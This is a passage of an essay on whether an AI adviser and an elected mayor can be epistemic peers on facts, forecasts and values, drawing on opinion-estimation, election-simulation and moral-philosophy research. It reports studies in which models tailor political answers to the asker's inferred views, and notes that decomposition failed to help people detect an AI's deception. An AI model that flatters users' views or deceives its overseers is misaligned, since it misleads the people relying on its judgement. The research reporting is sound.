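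Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians overestimate their constituents' conservatism partly because of who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39 per cent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative's office. Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians in four countries also overestimated conservatism on most subjects, but differences in who contacted them did not consistently explain the error. In the river town, the residents who ring the mayor's office may well be the ones who refuse to move.

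Butler is more optimistic about whether politicians know which issues voters care about. He and his colleagues asked over 850 politicians to estimate how many people would express an opinion on an issue, which is a reasonable proxy for how much the issue matters to them. Politicians correctly picked the more important of two issues over two-thirds of the time. I am less optimistic, because guessing would be right half the time, and their success rate is similar to the 71 per cent achieved by the politicians who misjudged which side the majority was on for an average of 2.3 issues in eight. Politicians also tended to play down an issue when they knew that voters disagreed with them about it. If the mayor opposed a buyout and a poll showed that the town wanted one, she might conclude that few people would base their vote on it.

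### How well AI systems estimate opinion

Researchers often test language models on public opinion by describing a person to the model, asking it to answer a survey as that person would, and adding up the answers from many such people. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared this method with asking the model directly for the percentages. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans, divided into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology.

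Asking the model for the percentages came closer to a group's average answer than having it play individuals in 73 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. When it played individuals, the model often gave the same answer all 20 times, as if everyone in the group agreed. Even when it was asked for percentages, its average answer for a group was off by 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a larger error for conservatives.

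The draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested about 30 models by having them play respondents to a 2021 American survey with 30 policy questions. The average error in estimated support ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for the weakest model. Each model correctly identified the majority position on between 63 and 93 per cent of the questions.

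A model could estimate the views of the whole public well and still make large errors about particular groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by 10 points for the public as a whole, but by 18 for Democrats and 30 for Republicans, so errors in opposite directions must have partly cancelled out. For Black Republicans, of whom the survey had 121, it correctly identified the majority view on only half the questions. Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on a person's party and made little use of other characteristics. Listing the same facts about the same people in a different order changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates by 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. These weaknesses are a particular problem for the mayor, because the people behind the levee are a small group whose views may differ from those of the town.

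Asking a model directly what voters think does not always produce an accurate answer. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined what models said during the 2024 American presidential campaign when researchers asked them what percentage of voters would view each candidate favourably. Compared with five polls, all nine of the models they could assess overestimated Kamala Harris's popularity, by 10 to 40 per cent. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Versions that could search the web were not consistently more accurate, even though polls on this question were online. The best forecasting systems of 2026 do far more research than these models did, so I expect them to make this mistake less often.

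Other results are more favourable to AI. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that models playing individual voters reproduced the result of the 2021 Czech parliamentary election with low error. The researchers gave the models no election figures, but the result could have been in their training data.

### Why the error figures are not comparable

Comparing the politicians' 17.6 points with Gemini's 8 doesn't show that the AI system is superior, because they answered different questions about different countries, and some questions are harder than others. The models in the draft by Shor and colleagues also had a description of every respondent, including his or her party, so they didn't have to estimate how many Republicans there were. The politicians had to rely on their own impression of the public.

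The models may also have been trained on the survey results, since many of the models came out after the surveys did. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on summaries of their survey results. The politicians, by contrast, estimated the results of surveys that were under way at about the same time.

The two figures also use different units. Gong and colleagues' figure of 0.147 measures the gap between average answers, not between shares of supporters. If a whole group moved from "strongly agree" to "agree" on a five-point scale, its average answer would change by 0.25 while the share in favour stayed the same. The figure of 17.6 points, meanwhile, is the average error of individual politicians. Averaging their guesses first would cancel out some of their errors, as can happen with the errors of thousands of simulated respondents.

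A fair test would give the same proposals to politicians and to a strong AI system before anyone published the survey results. For the river town, though, it matters little who would win, because a modest poll would probably beat both. With a random sample of 400 residents, the standard error of an estimated share is at most

√(0.25/400) = 0.025

or 2.5 points, which means that chance alone would put the poll off by about 2 points on average. Refusals and badly worded questions would add to that, but they would have to be very bad to add 15 points. As for the forty houses behind the levee, somebody can knock on every door.

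Once the poll exists, the mayor and the AI system can both read it, and neither has special authority about what the average resident thinks. (Whether the town should do what most residents want is a separate question.) The mayor's claim to be superior must then rest on her knowledge of what people will do.

### The Makerfield by-election

On 18 June 2026, voters in Makerfield, a constituency in north-west England, chose a new member of parliament. The main candidates were Andy Burnham, the Labour mayor of Greater Manchester, and Robert Kenyon of the right-wing party Reform UK. *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (University of Salford, 2026) describes how James Ransom of University College London and Richard Whittle of the University of Salford had six AI models vote in the election on polling day.

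The researchers used census data to create 42,265 imaginary voters, each with a sex, an age, an ethnicity and a level of household deprivation. For each vote, they gave the model a one-line description of the voter, the same short briefing on the election, and a ballot listing all fourteen candidates in random order. Four models cast ballots for all the voters. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, cast ballots for only 1 per cent of them, so their results are less certain.

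Four of the six models predicted that Reform would win, but Burnham won with 54.8 per cent of the vote to Reform's 34.5. GPT-5.4-mini came closest, with a prediction of 60.7 per cent for him. The models' estimates of Reform's share ranged from 38.5 to 80.5 per cent, even though every model had the same voters and briefing. As Ransom and Whittle note, nobody could have known on the day which model to rely on.

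All the models reproduced familiar patterns, with men and older people more likely to vote for Reform. But most missed what decided the election:

- Burnham's personal standing with voters
- tactical voting, in which opponents of Reform united behind Labour
- the appeal of Restore Britain, a new party attacking Reform from the right, which won 6.8 per cent

This was a severe test of one method, and it doesn't show how well a good AI adviser would have done. Most of the six models were small and cheap, and the researchers had them do as little reasoning as possible. The imaginary voters had no past votes or party loyalties. The researchers also didn't ask a strong model with access to the news who would win.

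Such a model would have found polls with Burnham ahead. The day before the election, JOE reported one that had him leading by 46 per cent to 41, and Brig (2026) reported another with a ten-point lead. These polls would have given the model good reason to predict that he would win. But he won by 20 points, so the model would probably have underestimated the margin, as would anyone else who relied on the polls. Tactical voting may partly explain the gap, since, according to Swingometer's *By-election update*, pollsters had underestimated it in earlier by-elections.

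### Who will bargain, defect or turn out?

A policy that is popular in a town can still fail, because its political feasibility depends on what particular people do: who turns out to vote, who trades support for something else, and who breaks a promise under pressure.

Suppose the buyout needs five votes on a council of nine, and only five councillors are inclined to support it. Each of them is 90 per cent likely to vote yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is

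0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If four of the five councillors always follow the fifth, who chairs the finance committee, the chance is 0.9. An AI system that has read all the minutes might correctly estimate each councillor's vote but be unable to determine which of these figures to use, whereas a mayor who has seen the five confer in the car park might know.

The mayor, then, is plausibly better placed to judge whether a colleague will defect or a deal will hold, but the surveys do not measure this. They cover only politicians' estimates of current public opinion. Walgrave and colleagues suggest that some politicians may have answered by imagining what the public would think after hearing them make their case. That would be a mistake about current opinion, but it might be a reasonable guess about what they could get passed.

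The Makerfield election offers a little evidence about insiders, and it is mixed. In Britain Elects' *The Greatest Gamble*, a Reform press officer dismissed polls that put Restore Britain at about 8 per cent, saying that his party's canvassing suggested something closer to 3. Restore won 6.8 per cent, so the public polls were more accurate than the canvassers' figure. But the press officer may not have believed that figure, because Reform was taking the trouble to send Restore supporters letters from its leader, Nigel Farage. Insiders can have better information and also a motive to misreport it.

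The same article has a better example of what insiders can know. Someone with access to the marked registers, which record who voted in past elections, compared them with the households displaying Restore signs and found that most of those households had no history of voting. This matters a great deal when forecasting who will vote, and a model given only a person's age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation can't detect it.

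Turnout is a weak point of simulated elections in general. Ransom and Whittle assumed a turnout of 55 per cent instead of having their models predict it, as Reskilled's *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs* (2026) explains, and the actual figure was 58.7. Synthetic Users, a company that runs such simulations, reports in *Clacton, Before the Count* that its runs for another English seat differed more on who would vote than on whom voters would support.

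AI systems do better at predicting political behaviour when the evidence is public. The Metaculus Cup that AI systems won included the question about data centre restrictions, which depended on what legislators would do, not on what voters thought. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play members of the parliament to predict their votes. Members of a large parliament leave long public records and belong to organised party groups. A councillor in the river town may never have voted on a buyout, and perhaps only her friends know why she opposes one.

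The mayor can also influence the council's vote, which is an advantage but not exactly knowledge. She can offer to repair a councillor's road in return for a vote, and she knows better than anyone else whether she is willing to do it. So when she says that the council will never fund a buyout, she may be forecasting the vote or announcing that she won't try to win it. The adviser could separate the two by asking her how likely the council would be to fund the buyout if she campaigned for it, and if she opposed it. If she answers 70 per cent and 10 per cent, her own unwillingness to support the buyout is the main obstacle to it.

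## Can they be peers on questions of value?

The mayor may refuse to campaign for the buyout because she thinks it would be wrong to break up the neighbourhood, and better forecasts wouldn't change her mind about that. Suppose she and the AI system agree on every fact and forecast, including that a buyout would cost the town $4 million less than a higher levee. Recommending or choosing either option then means judging whether keeping the neighbourhood together is worth the extra $4 million, even if nobody puts it in those terms.

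### Knowledge and authority

People who say that a mayor understands her town's values could mean three different things:

- She knows what is right, such as whether the town ought to give up $4 million to keep the neighbourhood.
- She knows what her constituents value.
- Voters have authorised her to choose among values for the town.

The AI system could know more than the official about what is right or about what constituents value. Her authority to decide is separate from such knowledge. If a recount overturned her election, she would lose that authority, but her opinion about the neighbourhood would be as likely to be right as before. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath draws the same distinction in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She says physicists are authorities because they know more about physics, while a political authority gets to decide.

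Knowing what constituents value doesn't settle what is right, unless the right policy for a town is whatever most residents want. For example, a comfortable majority on the hill might be happy to move forty families who would rather stay.

Winning an election can affect what the mayor ought to do. If she promised voters she would save the neighbourhood, she has an extra reason to save it. But the AI system can take her promise into account as easily as she can, so having made it doesn't make her the better judge.

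### Ann and Beth

Elga uses Ann and Beth's dispute about abortion to explain why political opponents rarely count each other as peers about what is right. The two friends are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. The independence principle requires Ann to set aside her reasoning about abortion when she judges Beth's credentials, but she can still rely on her views on the linked questions. Those views lead her to expect that Beth would be the mistaken one, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer about abortion, however clever and well informed she thinks Beth is.

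The question of a neighbourhood's value belongs to a similar cluster. The mayor and the AI system may also disagree about whether a town may press people to move for their own safety, and about what taxpayers on the hill owe to people who bought houses on low ground. If the mayor thinks the AI system is wrong about most of these questions, on Elga's view she should expect it to be wrong about the neighbourhood too.

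Its disagreement could even make her more confident. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure that the neighbourhood is worth keeping, and expects the AI system to be right about only three in ten questions of this kind. When it says that the neighbourhood is not worth keeping, the odds that she is right become

(0.7 × 0.7) : (0.3 × 0.3) = 49 : 9

or about 84 per cent. If the AI system applied the same rule to her, starting 70 per cent sure of the opposite, it would also end at 84 per cent. They would be further apart after comparing opinions than before.

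Elga considers the complaint that his view tells people to listen only to those who agree with them. He replies that Ann should still hear Beth's arguments with an open mind. Ann's low opinion of Beth's reliability affects only how much weight she gives to the bare fact that Beth disagrees.

A critic could also say that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about the linked questions, and should treat the whole cluster as a single dispute. Elga answers that once Ann sets aside her views on the whole cluster, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Ann can't judge Beth's reliability by her skill at mathematics or film criticism, because she would need an opinion about which skills make someone good at ethics, and she has set that aside too.

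Simpson finds this too convenient. It lets people ignore those who disagree with them most deeply while making them give way to like-minded friends over small differences, which seems backwards. He argues that if Ann has no neutral way to compare herself with Beth, she should withhold judgement about which of them is better placed and move towards a view midway between theirs. He also suggests that virtues such as thoughtfulness carry over from one subject to another, so Ann may have a neutral basis for the comparison.

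Simpson is right about Ann, but the mayor's case may be easier, because Elga meant his reply for very deep disagreements. He says that when two people share much of their outlook, each may have to count the other as a peer or nearly one. A language model learns from human writing, so it will probably agree with the mayor that owners deserve a fair price, that nobody should lose a home without warning, and that saving lives matters more than saving houses. The mayor can use this common ground to judge how well the model reasons about the questions they dispute.

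### Can anyone identify a moral expert?

If we could identify moral experts, the mayor could check whether the AI system was one. McGrath thinks that such experts may exist but that we cannot identify them. We can check whether a weather forecaster is reliable by going outside, and whether a cobbler is good by looking at the shoes. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, reach different conclusions about ethics, but we have no independent way to check which of them is more reliable, because we have to use our own moral judgement to decide.

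Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out McGrath's 2008 argument. Many people reject your views on contested moral questions, and without an independent check you have no more reason to suspect that they are wrong than that you are. Long study doesn't identify the experts either, because moral philosophers have not converged on answers. Sherman concludes that McGrath is committed to treating everyone as a peer on moral questions.

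This has odd results when combined with the equal weight view. Sherman tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning. But because a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it wrong, he would have to become highly confident that it is wrong. The mayor would be a peer of the AI system on questions about the neighbourhood, but also of every other person with an opinion about it.

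Singer proposed five signs of moral expertise: reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the main ethical theories, knowing the relevant facts, and having time to reflect. A capable language model does well on most of these. McGrath objects that students who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would also qualify, and that professors who show all five signs still contradict one another. The AI system's knowledge of ethical theory is therefore weak evidence that it has valued the neighbourhood correctly.

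We can also judge someone's moral reliability less directly. McGrath now accepts King's point that abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. Sherman adds that we already know such interests distort beliefs about other subjects. The mayor needs the neighbourhood's votes, which is a reason to be suspicious of her judgement that it is worth more than $4 million. An adviser with no stake in the outcome could be useful to her for the same reason that two people quarrelling might ask a passing stranger which of them is being unfair, an example McGrath recalls from Montaigne.

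McGrath also suggests keeping a kind of track record. If you have often disagreed with someone about moral questions and later come round to her view after more reflection or experience, you have some reason to think she is right about what you still dispute. The mayor could keep such a record for the AI system, but it would be misleading if the system had changed her mind by being persuasive rather than by being right.

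Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, rejects the demand for an independent check. Many people in the recent past thought slavery permissible, and if knowledge required such a check, we would not know that they were wrong. We have much better reason to believe that slavery is wrong than to accept the demand, so we should give up the demand. Fakhri instead proposes comparing your reasons for thinking someone is your peer with your reasons for thinking she has made a mistake. You have to revise your belief substantially only if the two are about equally strong.

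This seems right about slavery, but it doesn't help the mayor much. If the AI system recommended evicting poor families without payment, she would have overwhelming reason to think it was mistaken, but she has no comparable reason to reject a price of $3 million for the neighbourhood in favour of $5 million.

Much of what sounds like moral advice is factual. McGrath calls it impure moral deference when you accept someone's moral opinion because she knows more of the facts, as when students accept a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst. Pure moral deference means accepting the opinion because you think her moral judgement is better. Most people find it strange when a man says he is a vegetarian only because his wife told him eating meat is wrong. If the AI system says a buyout would do little harm because families in similar towns moved together and kept their friends, the mayor can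 reasonably defer to it about those families. It would be much stranger for her to adopt its view of the neighbourhood's value when she knows the same facts.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers an explanation of the strangeness. In a pure case, both people know the same facts and are equally capable, so the one who defers is deferring to a peer. McGrath herself remarks that it would be odd for one of two equally competent mathematicians simply to adopt the other's answers. The mayor can therefore refuse to defer to the AI system on moral questions without claiming that ethics is only a matter of opinion. On the equal weight view, however, its disagreement should still make her less confident, even if she does not defer.

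### If value judgements are not true or false

*Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* points out that we normally assume experts' claims are true or false and can be tested against evidence. Elga's definition of a peer relies on a similar assumption, because it compares how likely each party is to be mistaken. In a footnote, he invites readers who doubt that moral claims are factual to replace his abortion example with a contested factual claim. That protects his argument, but it doesn't help the mayor understand what it would mean to be a peer on questions of value.

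If value claims are not true or false, whether the two can be peers depends on what standard replaces truth. Early emotivists held that "abortion is wrong" means something like "boo to abortion". On that view, the mayor and the AI system are like supporters of rival baseball teams. Neither can be mistaken in supporting a team, so they are equally likely to be mistaken, but only in the trivial sense that both probabilities are zero.

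Relativists hold that a moral claim can be true relative to one person's values and false relative to another's. The mayor could then accept that the buyout is right by the AI system's values and wrong by hers. They could still disagree about what her own values imply. If she believes both that no family should have to leave and that no child should sleep below the flood line, the system may notice before she does that she can't satisfy both if the levee is unsafe. They would be peers if they were equally good at working out such implications.

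Something similar applies to constructivists such as Korsgaard, who think correct moral answers come from a procedure, such as asking whether everyone could act on the same principle. McGrath points out that some people would carry out such a procedure better than others. Modern expressivists, who think moral judgements express something like plans, could call two advisers peers if the plans they recommend hold up equally well as people learn more and think longer. How often the mayor comes to accept the AI system's view would be some evidence of that, though the same worry about persuasion applies.

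So an AI system and an elected official can be peers on questions of value even if there are no moral truths, as long as some ways of forming value judgements are better than others. The AI system must also have values stable enough to assess.

### The political leanings of language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 find that language models lean left by default. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-played conversations on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The exception, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero. No model's score shifted by more than 8.5 points between the first and last stages of the role-play. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger models tended towards the libertarian left, but warned that this doesn't prove that every model has a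 stable ideological preference.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested the stability of models' answers by changing only who was asking. They gave six leading models 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply, and compared the models' answers with those of real survey respondents. One condition added the words "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

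| What the model knew about the asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| nothing | 70–77% |
| university researcher studying AI | within 5 points of the above |
| progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models were closer to Democrats by default, and all six were closer to Republicans when a conservative Republican asked. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the models knew nothing about the asker, they chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, so even the default lean may partly be an attempt to please. (Some of the models may have read the conservative's sentence as a request to speak for conservatives, which would make the effect look larger than it is.)

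This undermines the method that Ann used to assess Beth. Suppose a conservative mayor asks the AI system several linked questions to find out whether it shares her outlook. If it has information about her politics, it may give conservative answers, and she may then count it as a peer because it has repeated her views. A progressive colleague who did the same could also count the system as a peer.

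In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts on X from about 200 politicians in governing and opposition parties in 23 countries, and had models respond to them. Each model answered five multiple-choice questions about a post, then wrote a reply to it and a comment to go with it. In the United States, most models favoured posts by Democrats over those by Republicans. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 42 of 100 posts from Russia's opposition and opposed 2, but it supported only 4 of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17.

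On many posts, though, the models took no consistent position. Gemma 3 12B, for example, took the same position in all three formats on only 714 of 2,000 posts. Some mismatches came from hesitant or qualified answers rather than outright reversals.

Developers also train models not to share political opinions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the goal as treating opposing views with equal depth and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reports that the scores on Anthropic's test of even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A high score doesn't mean that a model has no leaning, since Grok and Claude scored about the same on this test but leaned in different directions in *PoliticsBench*. If an even-handed adviser recommends the buyout but declines to say what the neighbourhood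 is worth, it still implies a value below $4 million.

### How steady are their moral verdicts?

The question of what the town owes forty families is closer to a personal dilemma than to party politics. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They had four models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge who was at fault in each story, then changed how the story was told without changing the moral conflict.

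Small edits to a story, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is about how often the models' verdicts changed without any edit. Changing the point of view, for instance by retelling a first-person story in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent. The verdict might therefore differ between a mayor who writes "I promised these families they could stay" and a clerk who writes "A mayor promised some families they could stay".

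The instructions mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied them in three ways, one of which gave the model only the story, the verdict stayed the same in 35.7 per cent of cases. This figure probably overstates the instability, because another model had to sort the free-form answers into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

Newer models may be steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested models from five leading families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of prompts, each pair presenting the same dilemma in different words. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to measure consistency precisely, and the test changed only the wording.

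A model's moral verdicts can be consistent and still follow the user's suggestion. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a model to give the same moral verdict whatever order the material came in. The training worked, but the model's verdicts still favoured whichever party was telling the story in 44 per cent of cases, down from 45 per cent. The model also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing. If the mayor and a landlord each described their quarrel to such a model, both might hear that they were right.

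### Openly partisan officials

Officials have political leanings too, usually stronger ones, and voters often elect them because of those leanings. The mayor stood for a party and promised to save the neighbourhood. Her partisanship may distort how she reads evidence, but it doesn't show that she values the neighbourhood too highly, just as a model's leaning to the left doesn't show that it values the neighbourhood too little. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how close models were to Democrats and Republicans, not to the truth, and being exactly halfway between the parties would not make a model more likely to be right about values.

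The mayor's partisanship is easier to allow for because everyone knows about it. A councillor who hears her praise the neighbourhood can take her party and her promise into account. To do the same with the AI system's values, he would have to find out what they are, and it may give him different answers from the ones it gives her.

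## Can each be the other's superior at the same time?

A councillor who can't tell what the AI system values can still use its flood forecast. He may think the system knows the river better than the mayor does, and that the mayor knows the families behind the levee better than the system does. If he is right, each is the other's epistemic superior on part of the question.

The standard definitions allow each to be the other's superior at the same time, on different claims. Ferrari and Pedersen, in *Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, define two people as peers "regarding p", where *p* is a single claim, so being peers about one claim doesn't make them peers about another. Elga points out that, for this reason, the equal weight view doesn't in general tell you to average all your opinions with an adviser's, despite its name.

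The AI system and the official are each other's superiors when the AI system is more likely to answer at least one component question correctly and the official is more likely to answer at least one other correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different case, in which one person's extra evidence offsets another's background knowledge on the same question. The AI system's and the official's advantages are on different questions, so the town can use both.

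### The river town in numbers

Suppose the town needs two yes-or-no answers. Will the river overtop the present levee within thirty years? Would most households behind it accept an offer? On questions like these, let the AI system be right 90 per cent of the time about floods and 60 per cent about households, and the mayor the reverse. (The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that an AI system predicts floods this well or that mayors predict sales this well.) If all the errors are independent, multiplying gives the chance of getting both answers right:

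| Who answers | Floods | Households | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system answers both | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Mayor answers both | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| AI system on floods, mayor on households | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Mayor on floods, AI system on households | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The AI system and the mayor are peers on the pair of questions but not on either question separately. They are also conditional peers on the pair, because when their answers differ on at least one part, each has about a 37 per cent chance of being completely right, and there is a 25 per cent chance that neither is. Janice and Danny had nearly the same record with their homework.

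These calculations assume independent errors, but dividing the work is better even without that assumption. Suppose the AI system is wrong about floods in 10 per cent of cases and the mayor is wrong about households in 10 per cent. One or both of these errors can occur in at most 20 per cent of cases, so leaving floods to the AI system and households to the mayor gets both parts right at least 80 per cent of the time. Either of them alone gets both right at most 60 per cent of the time, because each is wrong about the other part in 40 per cent of cases.

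The town also has to know who is better at each part. If it assigned the two parts by tossing a coin, it would get both right 58.5 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than if it left everything to one party. It could easily do worse. A mayor who grew up beside the river might insist on judging the floods herself and leave the households to the AI system because it has read the property files. The town would then get both parts right only 36 per cent of the time.

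List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, calls this kind of division a "distributed premise-based procedure". Specialists judge each premise, and the group derives its conclusion from their answers. Dividing a large group has a drawback, because fewer people judge each premise, but List shows that specialists need only a small advantage to make up for it. If 50 people are each right 60 per cent of the time about two premises, splitting them into two teams of 25 gives better results once specialising raises their accuracy to about 64 per cent.

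### What splitting the difference would miss

Suppose the mayor knows only that she and the AI system get both parts right equally often. When they disagree on both parts, she correctly treats the two pairs of answers as equally probable, so she can't choose between them. Each pair has only a 12 per cent chance of being completely right. Combining the AI system's flood answer with the mayor's household answer gives a pair that neither of them proposed, and it has a 73 per cent chance of being completely right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for such results in its definition of a successful human-AI team, since the team's joint prediction need not match either party's.

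Averaging their confidence on each part would do better, provided each is less confident on the parts where it is less reliable. If the AI system is 90 per cent confident of a flood and the mayor is 60 per cent confident that there won't be one, the average chance of a flood is 65 per cent, which favours the AI system's answer. But if the mayor is also 90 per cent confident, the average is 50 per cent, which favours neither answer.

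Averaging can go wrong even when both parties state their confidence accurately. Forecasters are calibrated if what they call 70 per cent likely happens 70 per cent of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated forecasts into yes-or-no answers will sometimes do worse than the worst forecaster, unless it always follows the same forecaster. Even then, the rule may follow a different forecaster who is completely certain.

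An invented record of 120 forecasts shows how this can happen:

| Number of cases | AI system's forecast | Mayor's forecast | Times the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | 8 |

The AI system and the mayor are both calibrated. Of the 100 events that the AI system called 90 per cent likely, 90 happened, and of the 20 that it called 40 per cent likely, 8 happened. The mayor's forecasts have the same record. If each answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 50 per cent, each is right in 102 of the 120 cases, or 85 per cent. In all twenty cases where they disagree, their average forecast is 65 per cent, which gives a "yes" that turns out to be wrong. Using the average therefore gives the right answer in only 92 cases, or 77 per cent. The forecasts alone don't show that when one party is doubtful and the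 other confident, the confident one is reliably wrong.

According to Peng and colleagues, collaboration can succeed if the parties judge independently, or if there is experience of how their judgments relate to outcomes and to each other. They recommend relying on experience, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an algorithm judge independently. Dividing the buyout question is consistent with their theorem, because the town always follows the same party on each part. The exception for certainty also allows a mayor who remembers that the town moved its river gauge to overrule a flood forecast that ignores the move, even if she follows the AI system on every other question about the river.

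A party that defers on part of a question can still have a useful opinion about that part. If the two parties' errors are independent and a flood is as likely as not, the AI system's flood forecast is 93 per cent likely to be right when the mayor agrees and 86 per cent when she disagrees. Her opinion adds less if she and the AI system both rely on the same consultant's report. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model. The more the person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability for which a person with AI help can do better than either alone.

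### Do the parts come apart?

Elga distinguishes clean disagreements, such as one over a multiplication problem, from messy ones that involve other controversies. The disagreement over the buyout is messy even on factual questions. Families are more likely to sell if they expect a flood, so a mayor who wrongly believes that the levee will hold may also underestimate how many would accept an offer. Her 90 per cent record on households might therefore depend on her predicting the river correctly.

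The town can deal with this by asking her how many households would accept if the town told them the AI system's forecast. Her answer now matters only if the flood forecast is right. If she is right about households in 90 per cent of those cases, the chance of getting both parts right is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

Sometimes each one's estimate depends on the other's. Returning land to floodplain gives the river more room, so the flood risk for the remaining houses depends on how many families leave. The AI system would have to forecast the risk if three households in ten left and again if eight in ten did, and the mayor would have to say how families would respond to each forecast. This takes longer, but each can still work on the part they know best.

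A more serious danger is that dividing a question loses its point. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small AI model, break difficult questions into about nine subtasks on average. People answered the subtasks on which the model was least confident, and the model then assembled a final answer. This raised accuracy over that of people working unaided by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts.

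It didn't help people detect deception by an AI. In one kind of case, the model divided a suspicious conversation about gardening into subtasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points. The comparison used only 122 test questions from eight sources, so the figures for single sources are rough, and the participants were not experts. Still, the gardening example is a good warning for the town, because someone could divide the buyout into hydrology, house prices and planning law without ever asking whether the families who stayed would still have a school.

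Dividing the work can help a great deal only if each party is often right where the other is wrong, and the same experiment suggests that the river town example overstates how often this happens. In the river town, the AI system is wrong about households and the mayor right in 36 per cent of cases. On the experiment's full set of test questions, the AI was wrong and the people right in only 8.9 per cent of cases, and the best way of choosing between their answers was right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for the AI alone.

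### How finely should the town divide the question?

The buyout could be divided into twenty parts instead of two, and a finer division can change who counts as superior. Suppose 30 of the 40 houses behind the levee belong to the people who live in them and 10 belong to landlords. The mayor, who is right about 90 per cent of households overall, might be right about 95 per cent of residents and 75 per cent of landlords. The AI system, which is right about 60 per cent overall, might be right about 50 per cent of residents and 90 per cent of landlords, whose decisions depend more on prices. The town should then use the AI system's forecasts for landlords, although the mayor is the better judge of households overall. This would raise the expected number of correct forecasts from 36 to 37.5 out of 40.

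Each further division leaves fewer past cases to learn from. If the town had only five earlier forecasts about landlords from each of them, the mayor would equal or beat the AI system about 42 per cent of the time by luck alone. Further division makes sense only while there are enough cases to detect a difference between the two.

Logic also limits which categories we can use to compare the two. The mayor is always right about floods in cases where she disagrees with the AI system and it is wrong, but nobody can identify those cases without already knowing the answer. Elga addresses a similar problem by saying that the circumstances of a disagreement should be described "just coarsely enough" for you to judge reliability before reasoning about the disputed point. By the same standard, we can compare the mayor and the AI system on "forecasts about landlords" but not on "forecasts the AI system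 gets wrong."

The choice of parts can even determine the conclusion. In one of List's examples, a committee of three experts considers whether particle pollution in a city is above a certain level, whether that level would increase the risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents are at increased risk. A majority says yes to each of the first two questions, but a different majority says no to the third. If the committee derives its conclusion from its votes on the pollution level and the causal link, it concludes that residents are at increased risk. If it instead votes directly on the pollution level and the risk, with every member's opinions unchanged, it concludes that they are not and has to reject the causal link.

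List warns that people can exploit the way a question is divided into parts. A mayor who wants the levee could add "Would the neighbourhood survive a buyout?" as a part, call it a local question, and claim superiority on it. The town can reduce this risk by agreeing on the parts before anyone answers them and by preferring parts whose answers can be checked against later events.

### Values inside the factual parts

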